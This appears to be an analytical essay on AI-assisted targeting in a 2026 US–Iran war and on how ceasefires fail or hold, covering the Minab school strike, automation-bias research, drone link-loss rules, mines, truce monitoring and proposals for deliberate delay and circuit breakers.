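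Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. The Pentagon has not given its own account. According to members of Congress, an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a report in April, and CENTCOM has held it since. In October, members of the House complained in a letter that the Pentagon had still not publicly accepted responsibility (Office of Representative Crow, 2026). A week later, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the nearly finished findings would stay unpublished until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. They were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

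The delay affects later strikes too. Cohen's sources said that CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from their interviews, although commanders could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. According to the House letter, CENTCOM's staff for preventing and investigating civilian harm had reportedly shrunk from more than ten people to one. Maven can list new targets minutes after a strike, but the people who might explain why a target was wrong have been delayed for months.

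### Whether AI played a part

Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the mistake probably came from a common wartime human error and was unlikely to have come from new technology. A former senior defence official similarly told the Post that the United States had been preparing target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and that he would have been surprised if the site had not already been on one.

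Other accounts give AI a larger role. The Post reported that during planning for the war, Maven suggested targets, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare writes that, according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, the school ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, though he calls AI's role in the strike unclear. O'Connor mentions several press reports that blamed overreliance on AI, old intelligence and ignored warnings.

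These accounts can all be true. The false entry was almost certainly older than the software that ranked it, so AI did not create the error. But the software may have moved the entry up a list faster than anyone could question it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

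Lewis also said that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so their AI tools don't have them. Software that can pick out a missile launcher in a satellite image could be trained to flag a playground, and it could compare every entry on a target list with a recent picture in the time a person needs to check a few. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told the Post that feeding a model current and accurate data had always been the biggest challenge. He added that anyone who thinks AI will "magically solve the fog and friction of war" is lying.

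### The strikes of June 2025

Eight months before the war, the American military attacked Iran very differently. On the night of 21 June 2025, in Operation Midnight Hammer, seven B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz. A submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan. The attack on Fordow and Natanz took about 25 minutes.

In *The Hour That Worked*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Burak Oktenli compares Midnight Hammer with the 2026 campaign. Before Midnight Hammer, planners had spent years deciding which weapon suited each site and how many it would take, so the crews carried out a plan whose hardest choices were already made. In the 2026 campaign, he argues, the speed of targeting removed the time when somebody would have checked the data. He wants people to exercise their judgement earlier, when they have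 time, and to leave a record that others can inspect, instead of approving strikes more quickly. He also fears that machine-speed targeting will leave allies no time to veto a strike.

Oktenli answers two objections. The first is that three nuclear sites that analysts had watched for years were a much easier problem than thousands of targets. He accepts that this explains part of the difference, but replies that the school was not hard to find and that the failure was that no step required anyone to ask whether nine-year-old data was still accurate. The second is that no army can script every operation. He agrees, and asks only that, at any tempo, there be an identifiable point at which someone confirmed the data.

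His first concession weakens the comparison more than he acknowledges. Suppose that one target in 1,000 is the result of a disastrous mistake, however the staff works. An attack on three sites would then have a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a target, and a day with 1,000 targets would have a 63 per cent chance. Midnight Hammer would probably have avoided such a mistake even if its method were no safer.

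If the reports of ignored warnings are correct, the platform was already prompting staff to verify old intelligence again, and commanders went ahead anyway. Another checkpoint would have helped only if someone had been unable, or at least unwilling, to skip it.

The strike on the school also doesn't look like a decision improvised at machine speed. The school was a fixed building, hit within hours of the start of a long-planned war, and had probably been on a list for years. Preparing targets early gives people time to think about them, but the information can go out of date. How recently it was checked matters as much as how much time people had to check it. Oktenli is still right to require that someone confirm the data, provided the confirmation is recent.

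Midnight Hammer was carefully prepared, but its results were also disputed. According to Cohen, a DIA assessment undercut President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, the White House was furious, and the agency's director later lost his job. That assessment came from the third and most thorough stage of the Pentagon's usual damage review. After Minab, analysts completed the first two stages within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third. One of Cohen's sources said senior leaders did not want a repeat of the previous year. An American official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

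### How often people accept wrong advice

A human check works only if the reviewer sometimes correctly disagrees with the software. The best evidence on how future officers do this comes from *What is Human in Judgment?*, by Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, which compares West Point cadets with the general public.

In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets the researchers contacted took part for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people from an earlier survey in nine countries who, like nearly all the cadets, had attended university and were 25 or younger. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI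 or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested or was still in testing. In some rounds, participants received no advice.

The main analysis used the five easier pictures, in which people could see enough to work out the right answer for themselves.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
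| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures account for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. They are about twice as high as the raw ones because the advice was wrong only about half the time. The error ranges are wide, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, but they do not overlap.

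The last row is less informative than it looks. The advice was right in only about half the rounds, so a figure of 44 per cent of all rounds would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The count probably includes many people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had no reason to change it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

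People can go wrong by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under great stress, overrode it.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when they heard that an adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they heard that it was still in testing (4.6 per cent), while the public made almost no distinction. This is sensible if the description is true, but it also means that officers who hear too favourable an account of a system will defer to it too much.

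West Point training may explain the cadets' better results, but the researchers don't claim to have shown that. The two surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets were already better at recognising the aircraft, though practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

Bad advice is probably harder to resist in targeting than in this task. Each participant formed a judgement before receiving advice, while a reviewer using Maven sees the proposal first. The participants also had the evidence in front of them. Someone reviewing the entry for Minab would have had to look for a recent image, and the experiment did not measure whether people do that. The experiment's advisers were wrong half the time, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was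 consistently very accurate, and a reviewer who has seen 500 good proposals in a row is unlikely to expect a bad one.

If 20 of 1,000 proposals were wrong and reviewers accepted the wrong ones at the cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent, one or two bad targets would pass. At the public's rate, three or four would. A second reviewer would help only if they had independent information, which also ended the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

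### Running out of targets

Fast targeting might still be worth its risks if it gave leaders more control over the war. Cooper says that American forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. Some figures support him. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 10 March that Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent since the war began and its drone attacks by 83 per cent. AI also cut the time it took to warn American aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to the head of the air force's special operations command. Fewer attacks and earlier warnings save lives, but Iran may have been firing less partly to conserve its missiles, as later estimates of how many launchers survived suggest.

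The wider war did not follow the same pattern. On 11 March, when American forces had hit about 5,500 targets, President Trump said there was "practically nothing left to target". They hit about 7,500 more by early April. Strikes continued after that month's ceasefire, and in July Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz.

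A long target list gives a government something to bargain with, because an enemy may concede to save what it has not yet lost. Suppose there are 13,000 targets worth hitting. Striking them all would take 130 days at 100 a day, but only 38 days at the actual average of about 340 a day. If the enemy's leaders need two months to accept that they must make concessions, a government striking at the faster rate can by then threaten only a wider war or strikes on less important targets, which may be closer to civilians.

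A fast campaign could also shock an enemy into giving way sooner, and one war can't show whether a slower campaign would have moved Iran. American commanders ran short of worthwhile targets in Korea and Afghanistan too, long before Maven. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, makes a more modest criticism. He told O'Connor that the systems exist to generate as many valuable targets as possible and do not address whether hitting more of them brings success. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. A staff that runs out of targets has to ask its government what to do next, and software that renews the list within minutes removes that occasion to ask whether more strikes would help.

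Faster planning could strengthen political control by letting leaders redirect strikes sooner. American air forces still plan each day's flights on a 72-hour cycle. A president can cancel a strike at the last minute, as Trump did in 2019, but sending the aircraft to a different target usually means waiting for a new plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could greatly shorten the cycle. If it took 12 hours, a government in negotiations could base the next day's flights on what the other side had said that morning. They found that the main obstacle is access to data, much of which is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units don't share.

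## What it takes to stop the fighting

A president can cancel a raid by reaching a few aircrews, but a government that wants to end a war has to reach everyone on its side who can still shoot. The enemy's government has to do the same at about the same time.

The two governments must also agree when and where to stop, and their soldiers must believe the order and obey it. Each side has to recall the weapons already on their way, or wait until they can do no more harm. Something will probably still explode after the agreed time, so each side also needs a way to tell an accident from a deliberate violation.

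Friction can help a government decide to stop, because it has more reason to when its army is short of sleep and ammunition. By late April 2026 American forces had fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and at least 1,500 air-defence missiles in the war with Iran. Some officials doubted that the United States could still fully carry out its plans for defending Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TWZ's *Trump Puts Out Kill Order On Iran's Small Boats* (2026). Once leaders have decided to stop, friction mostly does damage, because their orders still have to reach every missile crew and a hotline cannot deliver them.

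Suppose 100 units could open fire, and each has a 99 per cent chance of holding fire through a day of ceasefire. The chance that all 100 hold fire for a day is about 37 per cent (0.99^100), and the chance that they do so for two weeks is less than one in a million. If working radios and clear orders raise each unit's daily chance to 99.99 per cent, the chance of two weeks without a shot rises to 87 per cent. A government with a badly connected army cannot deliver a perfect ceasefire even if it wants one, so whether the ceasefire survives depends heavily on how the other side interprets the first shot.

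### New Orleans

British and American negotiators signed the Treaty of Ghent on 24 December 1814. On 8 January 1815 a British army attacked Andrew Jackson's lines outside New Orleans and lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured. Its commander, Sir Edward Pakenham, was among the dead. The Americans lost fewer than 100. News of the treaty did not reach New York until 11 February.

Faster news that the Treaty of Ghent had been signed might not have saved the men who died at the Battle of New Orleans, though writers often cite the battle as an example of deaths caused by a slow message. The treaty ended the fighting only once both governments had ratified it, and the US Senate did not approve it until 16 February 1815. London had also told the British commander, Edward Pakenham, to keep fighting until he knew that the president had ratified it. A telegraph would have helped mainly by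 carrying the text to Washington within a day, which might have let the Senate vote before the battle.

The negotiators knew that news would travel slowly and allowed for the delay in the treaty. Each side had to return any ship it captured off most of the North American coast more than 12 days after ratification, or elsewhere in the North Atlantic more than 30 days after ratification. For the most distant seas they allowed 120 days, which ran out on 17 June.

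The treaty that ended the War of 1812 allowed time for news of peace to reach distant ships, but not enough. On 30 June 1815 the American warship *Peacock* met the *Nautilus*, a smaller vessel of the British East India Company, in the Sunda Strait between Java and Sumatra. The commander of the *Nautilus* called across that the war was over. The American captain, Lewis Warrington, suspected a trick and ordered him to lower his flag. When he refused, Warrington opened fire and killed several of the crew. The news had reached Warrington, but he had no way to check it. Japan's government guarded against such doubts in August 1945 by sending princes of the imperial family to its overseas commands to confirm the emperor's order to surrender.

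### The ceasefire of 7 and 8 April 2026

President Trump gave Iran until the evening of 7 April 2026 to make a deal and threatened an unprecedented bombing campaign if it did not. Just under an hour before the deadline, the two governments agreed to a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan had helped mediate.

The American side seems to have stopped quickly. TWZ's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) reported that a B-52 bomber landed the next morning at RAF Fairford, an air base in England, with its weapons still under its wings. It had taken off the day before, and its mission was apparently cancelled on the way. A bomber is easy to recall because it is slow, and its crew stays in radio contact for hours and can turn round at any point before releasing its weapons. A ballistic missile fired from Iran reaches the Gulf states within minutes, and nobody can call it back.

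Iranian fire continued. On 8 April Kuwait reported an attack by 28 drones that severely damaged three power and desalination plants. A drone also hit a pumping station on the pipeline that carries Saudi crude oil to the Red Sea.

Iran's forces had prepared to fight on without orders from the top. In 2005 the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader, adopted what they called a mosaic defence, according to *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026). It spreads command among many headquarters so that the force can survive the loss of its leaders. The opening strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and other senior figures on the first day of the war. American and Israeli attacks then damaged the remaining communications, and the country was also under an internet blackout. On 7 April Iranian officials warned that word of the ceasefire would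 take time to reach their units.

The arrangements that made Iran's forces hard to defeat also made it hard for Iran's leaders to stop them, and the attackers had made this worse by damaging the communications those leaders needed to order a halt. American nuclear planners had seen this danger during the Cold War, and some of their plans held back strikes on the Soviet leadership so that someone in Moscow could still end the war.

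Even with perfect radios, units would not have known exactly what to stop when the United States, Israel and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire, because its terms were unclear. It was unclear when the ceasefire was to begin, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S., Israel and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire but attacks resume* (2026). Iran published its demands in Farsi with a phrase accepting its uranium enrichment, but the English versions its diplomats gave journalists left the phrase out. Pakistan said that the ceasefire covered Lebanon, where Israel was fighting the Iranian-backed group Hezbollah. Israel said that it did not, and on 8 April its forces reported hitting more than 100 targets there in ten minutes, too quickly for diplomats to settle the disagreement.

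### Unable or unwilling

Iran's warning about slow messages gave an innocent explanation for whatever its forces did next. Officials who meant to keep firing would also have had good reason to issue it, so the pattern of the attacks is better evidence of their intent than the warning.

*Much remains unclear after U.S., Israel and Iran agree* (Mroue, Gambrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that five countries warned of incoming missiles shortly after the announcement, and that the fire then stopped for a time. It resumed after an attack on an oil refinery on Iran's Lavan Island, for which Iranian state television named no attacker. The general pause suggests that most units had received the order, since units that had not heard would have kept firing at about the usual rate and stopped one by one as the order reached them. The renewed fire looks like retaliation. Weapons already in the air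 cannot explain it, because Kuwait counted drones that Iran had launched after eight in the morning, hours after the announcement.

Local commanders may also have acted alone. A force built to fight without its leaders has to give its officers authority in advance, and one of them may have answered the refinery attack without asking Tehran. In that case no message went astray and the government did not choose to break the truce, but a foreign officer watching the missiles on radar could not tell.

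Slow messages become a less plausible excuse as a ceasefire goes on, though. Suppose that every 12 hours the order reaches half of the units that have not yet heard it. After two days one unit in 16 would still not have heard it, and after a week about one in 16,000. On 4 May, almost four weeks into the ceasefire, missiles and drones hit an oil terminal at Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Schifrin and Barnhart reported it as the first Iranian attack on the Gulf's oil installations since the truce. By then, slow messages were no longer a plausible explanation. Iran's joint military command denied attacking the UAE, so the attack was a deniable act, like the Soviet flights over Korea.

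It was also hard to know whose willingness mattered. Trump extended the ceasefire on 21 April until Iran's negotiators could reach a "unified proposal", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Iran Ceasefire Has Been Extended. So Has the Hormuz Standoff* (2026). He said the Iranians did not know who was leading their country. The speaker of Iran's parliament replied that the nation was united behind its supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who by late May had not appeared in public since the war began. The day after the extension, the Revolutionary Guards fired on at least three ships and seized two. The Guards may have been defying the negotiators, or the government may have been using both to get better terms. Trump also had a reason to talk about a split, since it justified waiting instead of bombing.

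### Mines that stay after the order

In early March, Iran began laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's traded oil in peacetime. In April the Pentagon told Congress that Iran might have placed 20 or more mines, and that it had floated some into position by remote control with GPS, which made them hard to detect while they were being laid (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Pentagon also said that clearing the strait could take six months and would probably not begin until the war ended.

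Iran laid more mines during the ceasefire. Axios' *Iran deploys more mines in the Strait of Hormuz, sources say* (2026) describes crews dropping them from boats the size of small fishing boats, which carry two to four mines each. Laying 100 mines this way takes 25 to 50 trips. On 23 April Trump ordered the navy to shoot any boat laying mines and added that there was "to be no hesitation".

Iran may not have been able to clear all the mines it had laid. American officials told The New York Times that Iran lacked accurate records of where they all were, and that currents might have carried some away (Chihi, 2026). In August a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that only Iran knew where the mines were, according to Rudaw. Both sides had a stake in their accounts, since American officials had reason to make the Guards look careless, and Iran gained if tanker captains believed that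 only Tehran could guide them through. A captain who wrongly believes there are mines in his path will stay away just as he would if they were real, so the fog about the mines was useful to Iran and stood in the way of a settlement.

On 26 July, a tanker hit a mine in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the ship had strayed from the route Iran had designated, and Trump had already threatened to destroy Iranian infrastructure for every ship attacked (Ben Ari, 2026, *After two quiet days, oil tanker hits mine in Strait of Hormuz*). The explosion would have looked the same whether Iranian crews had laid the mine in March or the night before. If Trump had carried out his threat to the letter, he might have resumed heavy bombing over something Iran did before the ceasefire.

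Sensors eventually reduced this danger. Underwater drones searched the main shipping lane and found more than 100 objects that might be mines, and private contractors removed or detonated them. On 25 August, Trump announced that the navy had cleared the mines, and two officials confirmed this for the main lane, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). The work was finished about four months after the Pentagon made its estimate, although the two sides exchanged fire while it was under way, so the estimate had been too pessimistic. Iran had promised in June to clear the mines itself, but the agreement collapsed before it did. A cleared lane can also be mined again. Xinhua's *U.S. forces destroy 2nd Iranian sea drone suspected of laying mines* (2026) reported that in late November and on 3 December, American aircraft destroyed uncrewed Iranian boats that, according to CENTCOM, were trying to lay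 more mines.

Governments have tried for more than a century to make such weapons stop by themselves. A convention signed at The Hague in 1907 requires a moored contact mine to become harmless if it breaks loose, and a drifting one to become harmless within an hour after its owner loses control of it. Under a 1996 agreement, no more than one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. An army that scatters 10,000 of them could comply and still leave 1,000 live mines after a month and ten after four months.

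### When the link fails

Drones raise the same problem on a shorter timescale. An operator can call back a drone by radio, but radios fail and enemies jam them, so designers must decide in advance what the drone does when it loses contact.

| Rule when the link fails | What enemy jamming achieves during the war | What happens if the link is down when a ceasefire starts |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Sends the drone home | The attack stops |
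| Self-destruct | Destroys the drone cheaply | The attack stops, though wreckage may fall on people |
| Continue the attack | Little | The drone strikes anyway |

Armies that expect heavy jamming have a strong reason to choose the last rule, which is the worst one for a ceasefire. In Ukraine, manufacturers on both sides have fitted drones with software that keeps following a target after jamming has broken the link. If 200 such drones are in the air when a ceasefire begins and jamming has cut off 60, their operators cannot stop those 60 attacks. The danger ends when the drones run out of fuel, usually within hours, whereas a mine can remain dangerous for years. Governments could allow for this by scheduling the ceasefire slightly further ahead than the longest drone flight, much as the negotiators at Ghent allowed for slow ships.

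The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons bars a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact from choosing targets that no authorised person has selected. But the weapon may still hit a target that somebody selected before the link failed, even if the war has ended in the meantime.

From the late 1950s, American bombers on alert followed a safer rule. They flew towards the Soviet Union and turned back at a fixed point unless they received a coded order to go on, so a bomber with a broken radio would return home. By contrast, Iran's decentralised units in April 2026 apparently had authority to keep fighting, so a broken radio left them fighting. The bombers' rule protects peace but lets an enemy stop an attack by jamming the order. A weaker country that expects to lose its headquarters on the first day is unlikely to accept that risk.

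A reliable recall order creates a weakness, because an enemy who learns the code can use it. This is one reason the nuclear powers have not fitted their operational missiles with a command to destroy them in flight. Codes and checks make a false order less likely to succeed, but they also delay a genuine one, and a cautious crew may react as Warrington did.

### Watching a truce

The best evidence that monitoring helps comes from the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) and the book *Peace Time* (2004), she compared how long 48 ceasefires in wars between states since 1946 had lasted. She reasoned that an agreement can protect peace by giving each side more to lose from a new attack, by making each side's intentions easier to read, and by keeping accidents from growing into battles. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, guarantees from outside powers and joint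 commissions where the two sides discuss incidents were each associated with longer peace.

Governments that want peace may sign stronger agreements, and might have kept the peace without them. Fortna still found a link between stronger agreements and lasting peace after allowing for how decisive the war had been, how many people it had killed, how strong the two sides were and other factors. No statistic measures a government's wish for peace directly, and 48 cases are few. But the result fits the arithmetic of the 100 units, in which incidents are nearly certain and peace depends on what follows them.

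Sinai in the 1970s shows how sensors can help monitor a military pullback. In September 1975, two years after their last war, Egypt and Israel agreed that Israeli forces would withdraw from the Mitla and Gidi passes, which tanks have to use to cross the middle of the peninsula. Neither side trusted the other to stay out. From February 1976, American civilians ran fields of electronic sensors at the approaches to the passes, which detected the vibration and sound of vehicles. When a sensor reacted, an observer at a watch station looked for the cause. The Americans then reported any forbidden movement to Egypt, Israel and the UN force in the buffer zone between them.

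The technology came from the Vietnam War, when American aircraft dropped similar sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos to find trucks to bomb. Only one side received that data, whereas in Sinai both sides received the same reports, and neither could use a few sensors in a mountain pass to attack the other. Conditions in Sinai were also unusually easy, with narrow passes, an empty desert and two governments that wanted the arrangement. They signed a peace treaty in 1979, and the sensors were only part of the reason.

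In the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the sensors were far better, but there was nothing like this arrangement. CENTCOM said in December that more than 4,000 commercial ships had passed through the strait under American protection in recent months. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy said that traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month before the war to five or six a day, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Even spread over the eight months since the ceasefire, 4,000 ships come to about 17 a day. He may have been counting only some of the traffic, or one of the two claims was wrong. Better sensors would not have settled the disagreement, because only one side owned them and the other had no reason to accept its figures.

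In June, negotiators created a "deconfliction cell" to oversee the ceasefire in Lebanon. It sounds like one of Fortna's joint commissions, but Israel, which was doing much of the fighting there, was not a member. The members were the United States, Iran, Qatar, Lebanon and Pakistan, according to *Iran War Update* in the Cibola Citizen, a local American newspaper relaying the Institute for the Study of War.

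### A ceasefire with shooting in it

The truce of April 2026 lasted because officials declined to call the clashes violations, a reason that Fortna's account does not lead one to expect.

| Date | What happened | What officials called it |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 May | American forces sank six Iranian boats; missiles and drones hit the UAE | A "skirmish" (Trump) |
| 25 May | American forces struck missile sites and boats that were laying mines | "Self-defense strikes" (CENTCOM) |
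| 8–9 June | Iran shot down an American Apache helicopter; the United States struck back, and Iran fired missiles and drones | Retaliation that was "very important" (Trump) |
| 27–28 June | After drone attacks on ships, American forces struck ten Iranian targets, and Iran attacked American sites in the Gulf | Both sides would "stand down for now" (an official) |

On 5 May General Caine said that since the ceasefire Iran had fired at commercial ships nine times, seized two and attacked American forces, all "below the threshold of restarting major combat operations" (Rahn, Hubenko and Ford, 2026, *Iran war*). After the strikes of 25 May, a CENTCOM spokesman told Stars and Stripes (2026) that American forces were still "using restraint during the ongoing ceasefire". If officials had called these clashes violations, Trump would have had to resume the war or show that his threats were empty.

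This vagueness gave diplomats time. On 17 June Trump signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and could immediately resume selling its oil freely, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The deal broke down within two weeks, but negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June, two days after the last of those strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. A strict rule that any attack ends the ceasefire would have prevented both the memorandum and the meeting.

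The same vagueness left room for more attacks. When a reporter asked what Iran would have to do to violate the ceasefire, Trump answered, "you'll find out". An enemy who does not know the limit may cross it by mistake, but one who knows it exactly can keep attacking just below it. Iran kept attacking ships. In July CENTCOM's commander counted seven ships attacked in a week (Brennan 2026, *Iran live updates*), and American forces resumed heavier strikes and the blockade of Iranian ports. Officials told Axios in August that more than 500 ships had used the southern channel in 30 days and that Iranian weapons had hit about 2 per cent of them, or roughly one ship every three days.

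Another truce was in place by early August, but the memorandum's 17 August deadline for a final agreement passed without one. American forces struck an Iranian air-defence system on 6 November (Viviani, 2026, *US strikes Iran air defense system, unveils new effort*). By early December the talks had stalled, the blockade was still in force and each side claimed to control the strait. CSIS's *The Fragile U.S.-Iran Ceasefire* had raised the possibility that the ceasefire would itself become the settlement, with a permanent risk of flare-ups, and that is close to what happened. Tolerating small attacks almost certainly led to fewer deaths than returning to the bombing of March would have, but it did not stop the war.

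On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the strait and its pilot ejected safely. Two days later CENTCOM initially attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft in a "highly dynamic operating environment" after Iranian drone and missile launches (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026). In June American strikes had followed the loss of the Apache within a day or so. If officers had assumed in December that Iran had shot down the F-16 too, the United States might have bombed Iran over an American mistake.

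## Putting delay back on purpose

A rule requiring pilots to wait for a second identification before firing might have saved the F-16 that went down near the strait on 4 December. It might also have let an Iranian drone reach a ship. An armed force that wants fast machines and some of the protection that slowness gave must choose where to add delay, and each delay puts someone at risk.

### Delay by accident and by design

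Accidental friction can delay any message, even one that both sides need to arrive quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, it held up Khrushchev's offer to settle.

Much of the delay in command also adds no safety. Suppose an army needs six hours to launch a strike, one for each step of the command cycle, and officers can discover a mistake only while the commander is deciding. If the army cut the other five steps to 50 minutes in total and kept the full hour for the decision, it would have just as long to find mistakes and would strike in under two hours.

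Deliberate delay can also be limited to certain orders. A headquarters can require two officers to confirm an order to fire but let either of them order units to stop, whereas accidental friction slows both kinds of order.

People can remove a delay they designed, unlike one caused by mud on a road. Before the war with Iran, commanders reportedly bypassed alerts that intelligence was old. An enemy can also learn how long a fixed wait lasts and plan to finish an attack within it.

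Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen, writing in Erskine's collection, gives another reason for governments to keep some "slack" in decisions about war. A process optimised for expected conditions breaks when conditions change, as supply chains did during the COVID-19 pandemic, and spare time lets people improvise. He also suggests running virtual reality exercises at different speeds to find the point at which people stop exercising real control over a decision, which would help show where a delay is worth having.

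### Automatic halts

The New York Stock Exchange began halting all trading during steep falls after the crash of October 1987, and regulators added halts for individual stocks after the Flash Crash. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article on flash wars proposes a military version. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. A treaty would require every military AI system to have a circuit breaker. If the measure rose too fast, weapons and decision-support systems on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks, while sensors kept running so commanders could see what was happening.

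In the earlier model, two systems answer each other every five minutes, with each reply 20 per cent stronger than the last. A breaker set at twice the force of the first attack would trip on the fourth reply, 20 minutes after the fighting began, and give an officer the hour needed to review the exchange. But an attacker who opened with just under the limit, took an island and stopped would never trip it. The article's three authors admit that halts could favour aggressors. They would widen the measure to catch subtler attacks and let defenders respond in proportion. Defenders might still lose some ground in the short term, which the authors accept but a government whose island is under occupation may not.

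Each army would also have to trust the enemy's circuit breaker. The article offers the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for international control, but inspectors can't measure a threshold in a program the way they can weigh a stock of nerve agent. A government could fit breakers to its own systems without a treaty, so that its attacks stopped and an officer took over once an exchange grew too fast. That would remove its own contribution to the escalation, but it would have to be the first to stop shooting.

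### Checks and vetoes on targets

Software could enforce Oktenli's demand that someone confirm target data before a strike. For example, it could withhold a building's coordinates until a person had compared them with an image less than 30 days old. If each check took ten minutes, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for 20 teams. A government that chooses when to start a war can easily spare that time, and the check would probably have caught the mistake in Minab.

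The same rule would be useless against a truck or a mobile missile launcher, which may leave ten minutes after a satellite photographs it. An army that waits for a newer picture may lose the target. The permitted age of an image would have to depend on the target, perhaps weeks for a bridge and minutes for a vehicle. Someone must also be able to refuse requests to waive the check, or it will fail when staff are busiest.

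Allies can provide a check from outside the chain of command. In his RUSI commentary, Oktenli describes the "red card", the right of a contributing country's commander to refuse to take part in a strike that breaks that country's rules. To use it, an officer has to see the proposed target, the intelligence behind it and the legal basis. A targeting cycle of a few seconds leaves no time for that, and Oktenli says NATO's current standards don't explain how a red card should work at that speed.

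If five allies each need 20 minutes to review a target, reviewing it at the same time delays the strike by 20 minutes, and taking turns delays it by 100. A launcher can drive away in either time. Allies could shorten the delay by approving some classes of target in advance, such as any launcher that has just fired, and keeping their vetoes for everything else.

A country that uses its veto, or red card, can withhold its own aircraft and bases from a strike, but it cannot stop an ally that can carry out the strike alone. During the Kosovo war of 1999, the United States planned its stealth bomber missions outside NATO's shared procedure. One of those bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which American intelligence had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. Allied officers might have missed the error too, because the databases they would have consulted still listed the embassy at its old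 address. A veto therefore protects most when the country holding it has its own information.

### Limits on who may fire

A rule that a person must authorise any use of nuclear weapons guards against a launch that nobody decided on. It also leaves a country more exposed to an attack that kills its leaders. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared such an attack. The rule covers only the last step, so it is still met when a president has three minutes to decide and is looking at a screen that shows an attack as certain.

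Zala's proposed limits on AI-assisted warning data would apply earlier in the process. He would prioritise using the data for tasks such as planning evasive manoeuvres during an attack and checking compliance with arms control agreements. Moving a launcher because of a false alarm may worry the other side, but a government can move it back. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly recommends using AI for narrow questions that suit it, leaving people to interpret an enemy's intentions, and considering whether to rule out AI in some areas.

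Pre-delegation lets commanders act without waiting for approval. A government can restore the delay in some cases by limiting this authority to certain targets, places, weapons and times. An air-defence crew, for example, might have standing permission to shoot down missiles heading for its base, but need an order to hit the launcher across the border. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, urges leaders to give clear instructions on when commanders may delegate the use of force to autonomous systems and by what standards.

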